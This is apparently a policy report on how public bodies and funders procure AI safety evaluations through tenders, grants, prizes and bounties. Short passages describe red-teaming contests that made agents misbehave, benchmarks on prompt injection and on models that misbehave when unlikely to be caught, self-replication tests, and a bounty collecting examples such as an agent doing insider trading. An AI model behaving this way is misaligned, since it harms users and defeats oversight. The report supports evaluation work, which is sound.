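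The winners announced their contracts in early February 2026. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads the weapons lot for three years. Its subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise and Equistamp for building the tests, according to FAR.AI Staff's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis won the sociotechnical lot. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Work began with a meeting in January and will continue until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

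The budget is small for this much work. The weapons lot is €600,000 a year for six organisations, or €100,000 each on average, which might pay for one researcher. A single laboratory study can use up a good part of that. In 2024, AISI commissioned a randomised trial in which people with different levels of biology training would do a laboratory task with the help of internet search, an AI model or a human expert. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) gives the price as £210,281, about a seventh of the whole weapons lot. The Commission will probably get good risk models and a modest number of new private tests, and rely on existing tests for the rest.

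### What Britain and the United States have bought

AISI's early purchases were small. In January 2024 it hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, without a competition, to test models that use tools for biology. The work lasted eight weeks and cost £235,084 (DSIT, 2024). In July, Deloitte beat three other bidders to a £400,000 contract for a set of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). AISI ran that competition through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers, so it didn't have to advertise the work publicly.

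The partner contract for hacking and autonomous AI was much bigger. AISI received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and signed with Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025. It first estimated the value at £2.5 million but signed for £5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), which gives no reason for the increase. The description of the work is also very broad, covering research and evaluations that help officials understand AI security risks. AISI seems to have bought an extra team rather than a particular dataset. (It even hired a contractor, Smarter Society, for £2.3 million to administer its evaluation fund, as DSIT (2025) shows.)

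The American agreements are looser. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) shows that the agency first advertised for chemistry and biology tests on 22 April 2025. It wanted suppliers who could work as needed, and on 14 August it gave Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for any later orders. NIST set a total ceiling of $3 million for one year and up to four annual extensions. That five-year ceiling for chemistry and biology is lower than the amount AISI is paying its one partner for work on hacking and autonomy.

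SecureBio received its first order, worth $331,800, under the August agreement on 17 October 2025, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. The deadline for replies to NIST's search for dataset suppliers had passed a week earlier, but the order did not come from that search. It isn't clear whether the search has led to any purchase.

### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

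The specification for an AI test will often change during the work. NIST rewrote part of its statement of work while suppliers were still preparing their bids, as it disclosed in the fourth amendment to the notice. Once the work starts, a new model may solve half the tasks or treat them as fiction. The cost of such a change depends on how the buyer has agreed to pay.

A simple formula covers the main types of contract:

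P = F + sC

P is what the buyer pays, F is a sum agreed in advance, C is the supplier's actual cost, and s is the share of that cost the buyer reimburses. In a fixed-price contract, s is 0 and F is the whole price. In a fully cost-based contract, s is 1 and F is only the supplier's fee. The supplier's profit is:

P − C = F − (1 − s)C

Each pound the supplier saves raises its profit by 1 − s pounds. With a fixed price, it keeps the whole pound and has a strong reason to work efficiently. Firms that compete for the contract expect these savings and bid lower, so the buyer benefits too. With full reimbursement, the supplier keeps none of the savings and has little reason to look for them.

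A cost-based contract becomes the better choice when the buyer changes its mind. Suppose a firm has agreed to write the 500 deception tasks for a fixed price. After the first batch, the body finds that models detect that the office is simulated, and it wants a more realistic one. The firm only has to deliver what the specification describes. The change would cost the firm £300,000, but it can ask for £450,000 because the body would have to run another tender to replace the firm. Under a cost-based contract, the body would ask for the change and pay roughly £300,000.

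If S is the saving from a fixed price, n is the number of changes the buyer expects, and k is the extra it pays each time because it has to bargain, then a fixed price is cheaper when:

S > n × k

Suppose S is £400,000 and k is £150,000. Two changes add £300,000 in bargaining costs, so the fixed price is still the better deal. Three changes add £450,000, which is more than S, so the cost-based contract is better.

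The comparison leaves out the risk to a small non-profit, which can't easily absorb a loss and so will add a safety margin to a fixed price or not bid at all. It also leaves out that a fixed price lets the supplier profit from savings that make the tasks worse, such as hiring students instead of practitioners. An acceptance test will catch some of this. Under a cost-based contract, the supplier can instead pad its hours, so the buyer needs staff who can tell whether a task really took three weeks.

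A fixed price suits work that the buyer can describe fully in advance, like translating a finished test into 19 languages or writing 200 more chemistry questions of a type that already works. Reimbursing costs suits exploratory work, such as red-teaming a new model or finding out which situations lead agents to deceive people. Most alignment tests start as exploratory work and become routine, so a buyer could reasonably reimburse costs for the first 50 tasks of a 500-task test and pay a fixed price for the rest.

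Another solution is to place a series of small orders. Federal Compass describes basic ordering agreements as a tool for cases where the government doesn't yet know its requirements, quantities or prices. At £9,000 per task, a body that orders 50 tasks at a time can discover a bad design after spending £450,000 instead of £4.5 million for 500. But the supplier then has no guarantee of future orders and may not keep its experts on the payroll between them, so the buyer loses some of the continuity that made a direct contract attractive.

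Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency took a middle course when it planned a competition of up to 36 months to benchmark AI models for security work, with decisions in the 9th and 20th months on whether to continue, according to BidSonar's *IT Services for AI Benchmarking Competition* (2025). This schedule lets suppliers plan several months ahead and gives the agency two chances to stop.

### The small pool of suppliers

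Competition keeps prices down only if several firms can do the work, and the same names appear repeatedly in these contracts. SecureBio works for both NIST and the Commission. Deloitte won both AISI contracts for chemistry and biology benchmarks, and its American consulting firm has one of NIST's five agreements. FAR.AI is on two of the Commission's lots. Rethink Priorities has the £5 million partner contract and the contract for private hacking tests.

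The pool of bidders seems to be smallest for chemistry and biology. AISI's three competitions there attracted four, two and three bids, compared with 18 for the hacking and autonomy contract. That contract was far larger, which probably explains part of the difference, and nobody outside AISI knows how many of the 18 bids were any good. Still, it's encouraging that 13 smaller organisations thought it worth bidding.

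In October 2025, AISI paid SaferAI, a Paris-based organisation, £63,542.92 to review its risk assessment methods. It received one bid and held no competition. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) gives the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons", which means that only SaferAI could provide the service. This is hard to take literally, since GovAI, for example, was soon to do threat modelling for the Commission and could presumably have reviewed AISI's methods too. AISI may simply have known whom it wanted. That is fairly harmless for a £64,000 contract, because a full tender would have taken considerable staff time to save perhaps a few thousand pounds. It would be more worrying if AISI used the same reason for a contract worth millions.

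When SecureBio adapts its virology test for the Commission, European taxpayers don't have to pay for a second one from scratch, and SecureBio can use its experience from American work. But if its staff have overlooked a way a model could help an attacker, the American and European tests may both leave it out, and a leak from one office could spoil tests for both governments. A buyer that hires another government's supplier should ask for tests that the other government doesn't have, and get a different organisation to check them.

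The paperwork also keeps people out. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts, complains that the same standard consultancies win AI tenders by default because they know the procedures, even when they know little about AI. He advises organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and says every bidder needs at least one significant past project. His employer profits from the problem he describes, and the weapons lot went to a group of AI safety specialists rather than a standard consultancy. The sociotechnical lot fits his description better, since it went to Technopolis, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. That experience is useful, but it also gives Technopolis an advantage over newcomers.

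Far more people can write a good virology question than there are organisations that can win a government contract for one. A contractor can hire some of these people, but only those it knows about and who accept its terms. A university researcher with a clever idea for a deception test but no company or past contracts will rarely get through a tender like the Commission's, even though the idea may be better than anything in the specification.

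## The case for open calls

In an open call, the buyer describes a problem and applicants propose what to make, whereas in a tender firms compete to make a product the buyer has already described. A university researcher with a good idea for a deception test can answer an open call without owning a company or having won a contract before.

For example, the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda for one of its grant programmes, calls for ways to turn alignment's conceptual problems into measurable tasks. One topic is scalable oversight, which here means assessing AI on work that people lack the expertise, money or time to check. One applicant might propose long mathematical proofs with a planted error, and another a simulated law firm where trainees supervise an AI that knows more law than they do. An official drafting a tender would have to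 pick one of these before knowing whether either works.

### Betting on several designs

The main argument for open calls is that the buyer often doesn't know what to ask for. Suppose a public body has £4.5 million for deception tasks at £9,000 each, and its own design has a 50% chance of working, meaning that models respond to the situation as if it were real. A tender for that design buys 500 tasks, with a 50% chance that they are all useless.

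With the same money, an open call could fund nine teams, each writing about 55 tasks to its own design. Suppose the outsiders' ideas are worse on average, so that each has only a 25% chance, q, of working. If n teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one design works is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For nine teams, that is about 92%. But the call produces only about 125 usable tasks on average, compared with 250 for the tender, because most of the money goes to designs that fail. The call is therefore better when finding a design that works matters more than getting a lot of tasks.

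The body could also combine them by giving four teams a total of £2 million, then spending the other £2.5 million on about 280 more tasks of the best design. There is a 68% chance that at least one of the four works, and the average number of usable tasks is about 245, nearly as many as with the tender. If all four fail, the body still has the £2.5 million.

These figures assume that the teams fail independently. If all the teams simulate an office and models learn to recognise simulated offices, the teams will fail together, so the buyer should choose proposals that differ. A buyer that is 90% sure of its own design should just order the 500 tasks.

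The other argument is that open calls reach people the buyer has never heard of. AISI's tenders for chemistry and biology work attracted between two and four bids each. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That call was far broader, and many of the applications were presumably weak. But the winners included economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and they would hardly have bid for a government testing contract. (TELOS would accept unsolicited proposals for much the same reason.)

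### From publication to award

The Alignment Project's 2025 round shows how a call works. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the steps.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest by 10 September, with a rough budget. AISI checked that they were eligible, and its own researchers then judged the ideas on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's capacity. A proposal had to meet all five criteria.

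AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a researcher, called a Research Sponsor, who spent about three weeks helping to improve the proposal. In a tender, coaching one bidder would be unfair to the others. Full applications, with a project plan and detailed costs, were due on 15 October. The panel that reviewed them excluded the sponsors, since they might favour proposals they had helped write. A selection board made the final decision.

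AISI planned to tell the winners in November. The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, though the winners may have heard earlier.

Grantees must submit a final report and whatever else they agreed to produce, which can be papers, code, simulations, experiments, prototypes or services. A team could therefore meet its obligations with the report and a good paper, without producing a dataset. Grantees own the results, and the funders get a free worldwide licence to use them. The funders decide case by case whether a grantee needs permission to publish.

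A buyer that wants data can ask for it explicitly. *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a British government funding competition, requires each project to deliver an openly accessible dataset, a definition of the task, and software that lets outsiders run the test. Each project must also deliver a full annotated dataset and state its licence and access terms. This seems to let a team publish part of its data and restrict access to the rest, which would suit an alignment test well.

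### AISI's three grant programmes

AISI's first programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on protecting hospitals, banks and other parts of society from AI failures. It started with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 300 teams applied and 20 won grants.

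The Challenge Fund came next, with £5 million for work on AI misuse, safeguards and related problems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists the fund's closing date as 1 August 2025.

The Alignment Project is much bigger. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and reached £27 million after more partners joined, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, so the project gets some of its funding from companies whose models AISI tests.

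| Programme | Money | Size of grant | Applications | Awards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million at first | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 | Closed |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Over 100 in three months | Not identified | Closed |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | 60 | Closed |

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second Alignment Project round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer more academic grants. Researchers who missed the first round therefore can't plan on applying to a second.

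None of these programmes has clearly produced a major test dataset. At least two of the 20 systemic projects included plans for evaluations, one of AI agents that operate computers and one of how well groups of agents cooperate. The three projects that AISI picked out from the Alignment Project's winners are about designing safer systems, economic theory and more predictable training. Many of the grants are recent, and producing datasets wasn't their main purpose, so their results so far are weak evidence about whether a call for datasets would work.

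AISI sponsored the dataset behind *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). The dataset contains 24,189 labelled passages about AI from companies' annual reports, and anyone can reuse it for free. But it tracks what companies disclose and doesn't test models, and it isn't clear whether AISI funded it through an open call.

In a smaller British call, the university-based AI Hub in Generative Models offered £400,000 for open-source dataset projects and received almost a hundred applications, according to its *Universities awarded £400,000 to build datasets shaping the future of AI*. One winner, at the University of Sheffield, is building a benchmark for checking claims against documents. So researchers will propose datasets for fairly modest sums if a funder invites them to.

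### The Open Philanthropy call

Philanthropy has a better record of getting tests from open calls. In November 2023 the American funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents. The British and American governments did not pay for the call, but by early 2025 their institutes had used at least two of the resulting benchmarks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These included LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory skills such as designing biology protocols, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days.

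Open Philanthropy launched a second call in 2025, offering grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects of six months to two years. It argued that existing tests were too easy and covered only some of the serious risks. A low score on these tests could suggest that a model wasn't dangerous, but a high score didn't show that it was. Cybench, for instance, doesn't test whether a model can find the kind of unknown security hole that elite hackers look for.

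Open Philanthropy also complained that evaluators could measure what a model does today but not predict what it would do after a change in its tools or training. Its third complaint was that outside testers had too little access to models, and that tighter security at the companies would reduce it further.

Open Philanthropy's call let applicants choose the tasks, but they had to explain how the ability they tested could contribute to a catastrophe. It preferred tasks that resembled the work of real professionals, but would accept others if applicants could argue that those tasks measured the right ability. The tasks would probably need to take top experts days or more to complete, and each benchmark had to keep some test items private. A public buyer could copy most of these requirements, because they rule out weak tests without telling applicants what to build. The buyer would need to raise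 the difficulty standard, because models have improved a great deal since early 2025.

That call has also closed. The AI Safety Fund, which is backed by AI companies and philanthropists and totals more than $10 million, stopped taking proposals for its latest call in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

### Evidence from the US Air Force

The best causal evidence on open calls comes from outside AI. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje et al., 2024) studied the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. The Air Force had long held competitions on narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

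Both kinds of competition used the same review process. Evaluators scored the proposals, and the money available determined the cut-off. Firms just above the cut-off are probably about as good as those just below it, so if the winners later do better, the award is the likely reason. Howell and colleagues used this method, called regression discontinuity, on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before. They tracked the results until early 2023.

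| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Size relative to the average firm's chance | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | 69% | None detectable |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | Over 100% | None detectable |
| Patent | +8.9 points | 79% | Slightly negative |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | 194% | None detectable |
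| Further small-business awards | None detectable | – | Positive, roughly three times the average |

The open awards were also cheaper, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. The effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 12 points for venture capital are the full effect of an open award or how much its effect exceeds that of a conventional one. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which may have wanted its reform to look good, but the main results held up under many alternative analyses.

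The open competitions may simply have attracted firms that had more to gain from an award. Howell and colleagues checked this using 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, awards on broader topics also led to more patents than awards on narrow ones. On the most pessimistic assumptions, unmeasured differences between firms could explain about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital.

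Howell and colleagues think that the open competitions worked because firms brought useful technology that the military hadn't known about. That explanation carries over fairly well to test datasets, because a researcher who has spent a year watching agents deceive people knows things that a procurement official doesn't.

These effect sizes don't apply to evaluation datasets. A start-up with an open award could show investors that the Pentagon, an enormous customer, was interested in its product, and AISI has nothing comparable to offer. Few deception tests will attract venture capital or lead to a patent. The later military contracts may not have been for the technology in the original proposal, so they aren't evidence that the Air Force got good value from the award itself. A better measure for datasets would be whether testers use them, but nobody seems to have compared open and specified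 calls that way.

The effect on military contracts was 16.4 points for firms outside aerospace and defence, compared with 9.4 for the full sample. This suggests that open calls work best for products with many possible users, which would include a general test of whether AI agents hide their mistakes but not a secret test of knowledge about nerve agents.

For a field with so few suppliers, the finding on repeat awards may matter most. Winning a conventional award seems to have made firms more likely to win another, though the evidence is weak. Nearly all the firms that applied to the open competitions in 2020 had won no Air Force small-business award in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of conventional applicants in 2019. A testing institute that keeps hiring the same few organisations could use open calls to find others.

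### The drawbacks of grants

A grant pays for effort, so the buyer may pay for a year's work and get nothing it can use. AISI limits its losses by paying monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and it can stop a failing project or ask for some of the money back. The Challenge Fund originally paid only when a project ended. According to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, AISI changed this after feedback from applicants, because waiting for the money was hard on small organisations. A buyer that insists on finished work before it pays will lose some of the newcomers it wanted to attract. It could instead pay a team monthly to build 20 trial tasks, and pay for the rest only if those pass an acceptance test.

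Academic grantees also need to publish, and a published test can leak into training data. The Alignment Project's standard terms make this hard to prevent, since the grantee owns the dataset and the funders only have a licence to use it. But an academic career depends more on papers than on releasing every test item. A team that writes 500 tasks could publish its method, its results and 50 of the tasks, and give the other 450 only to the buyer. The buyer has to state this restriction in the call, because a researcher who learns of it after winning may reasonably refuse.

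Upkeep is a bigger problem. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* had to be spent within 12 months, and even Open Philanthropy's grants lasted two years at most. LAB-Bench, from the 2023 call, was already losing its value by early 2025, because an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five categories that Open Philanthropy counted.

The obvious remedy is to give the best projects a maintenance contract. The Air Force similarly lets the winners of its small first awards apply for larger ones. Howell and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Che and others arguing that when firms propose their own ideas, the firm with the winning idea should get the follow-on contract. A public body should announce the possibility of a maintenance contract in the original call, so that other applicants can't complain later that it skipped a tender.

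The shortage of reviewers is the hardest drawback to fix with money. Judging a proposal for a deception test requires someone who knows how models behave and how experiments go wrong, and such people are usually busy running their own tests. For the systemic grants, two British research funders organised more than 150 outside reviewers, about one for every two applications. They cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. The supply of reviewers was generous, but those grants covered subjects such as law, transport and workplace safety, where Britain has plenty of experts.

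The Alignment Project relied on AISI's own researchers for the first round, and planned to give applicants an answer eight days after the deadline. Reading 800 applications at half an hour each takes 400 hours, which would occupy nine people full-time for the six working days available, even with only one reader per application. Half an hour is a short time to judge whether an unfamiliar idea is brilliant or confused, so a tired reviewer will probably favour applicants with familiar names, which would undo much of the benefit of opening the call to strangers.

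Open calls also take up applicants' time. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent two days on the first form, that adds up to almost seven years of work. Those rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback, so they learned little from applying.

A buyer can reduce the reviewing load by narrowing the topic, borrowing reviewers from a research council, or asking for a one-page idea and two sample tasks. The sample tasks would probably help most, because a reviewer can run them on a model instead of guessing from a proposal whether the team can build what it describes.

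## The case for prizes and bounties

With a prize or a bounty, the work exists before the buyer pays, so the buyer can run it on a model instead of judging a proposal. The buyer pays nothing for failed attempts and spends only the time needed to assess them.

The buyer also doesn't have to know in advance who is good at the job. In spring 2025, AISI sponsored a month-long contest in which anyone could try to make AI agents misbehave. The winner, who goes by zardav, beat thousands of others. AISI would have been unlikely to find zardav through a tender. Open entry matters for alignment data because someone who spends every evening provoking chatbots may know things about their behaviour that a consultancy doesn't.

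### How much work a prize attracts

The simplest economic model of a contest treats it as a lottery. Several equally able entrants compete for a prize V, and each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending. If one entrant spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is:

V × x/(x + Y) − x

The entrant keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n identical entrants, each spends the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives:

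x = V(n − 1)/n²

SafeBench, a competition for new AI safety benchmarks run by the Center for AI Safety, awarded $250,000 and attracted nearly 100 submissions, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. For 100 entrants, the model predicts that each would spend $2,475, or about 50 hours of work at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. The table shows how this changes with the number of entrants.

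| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $62,500 | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| 5 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $22,500 | $225,000 | $2,500 |
| 100 | $2,475 | $247,500 | $25 |
| 500 | $499 | $249,500 | $1 |

With 100 entrants, the sponsor gets almost as much work as it pays for, but that work is split into 100 small entries. Fifty hours each is too little to build a decent set of agent tasks. A sponsor that wants substantial entries would do better to admit ten finalists. Each would do nine times as much work, and the total amount of work would fall by only 9%.

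The model has a single prize, whereas SafeBench had three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. This makes little difference, because if the judges drew the eight winners one after another by the same lottery rule, each entrant would spend about $2,400. The model also assumes that entrants are equally able, which matters more. A student who hears that a Stanford team has entered may not bother, and then the Stanford team needn't try so hard. Finally, the model assumes that entrants know how many rivals they have, don't mind risk and care only about the money. People who dislike risk would spend less, and people who want a reputation would spend more.

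The model also assumes that people do the work because of the prize. For SafeBench, that assumption looks doubtful.

### SafeBench and the benchmarks that already existed

The SafeBench competition opened on 25 March 2024 and closed eleven months later. According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, entrants could submit a paper they had already written if it had come out after the opening date, so a benchmark that was nearly finished when the competition opened could win. Entrants had to make their code and data public, but the organisers would decide case by case whether this applied to data on dangerous capabilities.

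At least two of the eight winners had other funding. Cybench, which won a first prize, came out of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals, and two Stanford research centres developed it, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications, won a second prize. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences had supported it, and the US institute now known as CAISI had contributed to its development. Schmidt Sciences also sponsored SafeBench, so it helped pay for CVE-Bench and then for the prize.

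*CVE-Bench* (2025) reports that setting up the application and reproducing the attack typically took 5 to 24 person-hours for each of its 40 tasks. That makes 200 to 960 hours of work, which would cost $10,000 to $48,000 at $50 an hour. The prize was $20,000 and about one entrant in twenty won, so an entrant could expect about $1,000 on average, too little to justify entering for the money alone.

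Two other winners probably didn't need the prize either. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs had released it and presented it at a leading machine learning conference before they won, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). *Poser* (2024) consists of 324 pairs of models, in which one model behaves well and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to get caught. It appeared in May 2024, at most ten weeks after SafeBench opened. Its three creators could have built it in that time, but they had more likely started before the competition began.

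The origins of the other four winners are less clear. One, BioLP-bench, tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols and has a single author, who may be the sort of person a prize should reach. Overall, though, SafeBench seems to have rewarded work that universities and grants had mostly paid for. That can still be useful, since the prize drew attention to good benchmarks and may have encouraged people to release their data. But a public body shouldn't assume that $250,000 would pay for eight new benchmarks.

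### Humanity's Last Exam

The prize for Humanity's Last Exam brought in new work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, with those who had more questions accepted listed higher, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale AI supplied the prize money, and organisers from both bodies judged the questions. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale's employees and current contractors couldn't win, and nobody could appeal.

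*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used automated screening to cope with a shortage of reviewers. Writers had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers accepted it for review only if the models failed. The paper reports more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000, so the screening removed about four in five before a person had to read them. After the human reviews and the release of the exam, the organisers also asked the public to report errors.

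The prize pool for *Humanity's Last Exam* averaged $38 for each of the 13,000 questions the models failed, and few specialists would write a graduate-level question for that amount. There were only 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned their writers no cash. One contributor reports on a personal page about the exam that they had 14 questions accepted and received $500 in total.

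Co-authorship was probably much of the incentive to contribute. The contributors came from more than 500 institutions and were mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, who tend to value being named on a well-known paper. The paper later appeared in *Nature*, according to a Texas A&M University (2026) article about one of the university's own contributors. A public buyer could offer co-authorship even for a secret test, because listing contributors doesn't reveal which questions they wrote. Contributors to the exam's private set were also eligible for co-authorship.

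The design is harder to apply to alignment. The organisers banned questions that were open-ended or called for subjective judgement, which rules out most tests of conduct. They also banned questions about weapons and virology. A buyer of deception tasks could copy the automatic filter by accepting only tasks in which some current model deceives its manager. But the test would then leave out situations that current models handle honestly and later ones might not.

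### A public contest for a red-team corpus

The AISI contest that zardav won is the best example of a government using prizes to buy a red-team corpus. The security company Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies added to the prize money. Entrants tried to get 22 anonymous models to misbehave in 44 specified ways through chat. The organisers released these targets in four waves. AISI's staff helped calibrate the automatic judge and reviewed appeals by hand, and the American institute helped with the judging.

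Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, and paid $171,800 to 161 people. That is less than $3 in prizes per success, excluding the cost of the platform and the judges' time. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) also used the data in a research paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

Gray Swan awarded prizes for the overall ranking, for the number of successes, for being first to make a given model misbehave in a given way, and for newcomers who succeeded once. It also paid people who caught models refusing harmless requests. The ten best entrants won a combined $53,712, or 31% of the total, and fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. The person in fourth place earned the most, at $9,262, presumably by winning money in the other categories.

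The top five each had 924 distinct successes and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably elicited all 44 misbehaviours from 21 of the models. After that, the ranking rewarded speed rather than anything AISI could learn from. The 62,000 successes average about 64 for each combination of model and misbehaviour. Some will reuse the same trick, but repetition is less wasteful here than in an exam, because a red-team corpus is meant to collect different routes to the same failure.

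The companies that co-sponsored the contest get the full set of attacks, which they can use to strengthen their next models. That is good for safety, but it means AISI can't use those attacks later as a surprise test of the same companies. Both governments seem to have liked the format. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a later Gray Swan competition, has co-authors from AISI, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

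### AISI's evaluation bounty

UK AISI's own bounty, opened in autumn 2024, was more like ordinary commissioned work. The institute asked for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet, and also offered to buy software that helps agents perform better. It received so much interest that it extended the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December.

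Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed got the £2,000 for computing, feedback as they worked and, if they wanted, an introduction to others with similar ideas. They had to build the test with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and meet the requirements that Black and colleagues had published. Applicants who heard back on 19 January, the last day for replies, had eight weeks until the final deadline of 15 March 2025.

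AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development. If the lower rate applies to its lower estimate of £3,000 per task and the higher rate to £15,000, a task would take 30 to 75 hours. Those rates are good wages, but only for people whose tasks AISI accepts. Someone who thinks their task has an even chance of acceptance would expect to earn £50 to £100 an hour on average.

AISI's bounty is the closest any government has come to testing the method on expert-built evaluations, but AISI doesn't seem to have published how many tasks it accepted. The £2.3 million contract to administer AISI's evaluation fund gives a clue, because it was probably linked to the bounty. According to a Contracts Finder (2025) notice, the contract was meant to obtain far more outside evaluations and ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, about two weeks past the bounty's final deadline. The notice doesn't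 mention the bounty, however.

The £2.3 million probably includes money for the people who built the evaluations, since five months of paperwork is very unlikely to cost that much. At £9,000 each, the full sum would have paid for about 255 bounty tasks. The real number was presumably much lower, because the contractor needed a fee and the fund may have had other uses.

In July 2025, DSIT signed the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities for research on hacking and autonomous AI, which overlaps with the subject of the bounty. There is no stated connection between the two, and AISI may have wanted both from the start, so the contract does not establish that the bounty had disappointed AISI.

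### Paying for each item or only for the best

Suppose an expert can write a deception task for £6,000, and a public body pays £9,000 for each task it accepts. If R is the payment, p the chance of acceptance and c the cost, writing the task makes sense when:

p × R > c

Here the expert needs p to be more than two in three. Someone who has read the criteria and tried the task on a few models can judge fairly well whether it is. If the first task fails, they lose £6,000 and can stop.

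Suppose the body instead offers £1 million for the best set of 50 tasks. A set costs £300,000 to write, so the expert needs at least a 30% chance of winning to break even. If all entrants are equally good, there can be no more than three, including the expert. The expert usually can't know how many there will be, and everyone but the winner loses £300,000. Most experts would stay away or submit something they had already built, as seems to have happened with SafeBench.

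A bounty is therefore the better way to buy many separate items that are each useful on their own, such as deception tasks, when the buyer can write down what counts as acceptable. A prize is better when only the best result is useful. For example, if the body wants software that detects when a model is lying, it needs one good detector and has little use for more. A prize also suits cases where judges can recognise good work but can't write the criteria beforehand.

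A programme's name doesn't always show whether it is a prize or a bounty. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a "misalignment bounty" for five weeks in 2025, asking the public for examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that it received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, with one payment of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. With so few winners, it worked as a prize. Under the contest model, 295 people competing for $3,750 would spend less than $13 each. Yet entrants had to package a prompt, a description and a working environment, so they must have taken part mainly out of interest.

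Palisade's contest is also the closest of these programmes to collecting alignment data. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in each environment, had an AI judge read the records, and then had people review every example. The misbehaviour was supposed to arise without contrived prompts, so a trading bot that committed insider trading on its own initiative would have been a strong example. But entrants could keep revising a scenario until it met the criteria, so the collection shows that such behaviour is possible, not how common it is. One criterion was "viral potential", which is reasonable for a group that wants to alert the public, but a testing institute should leave it out.

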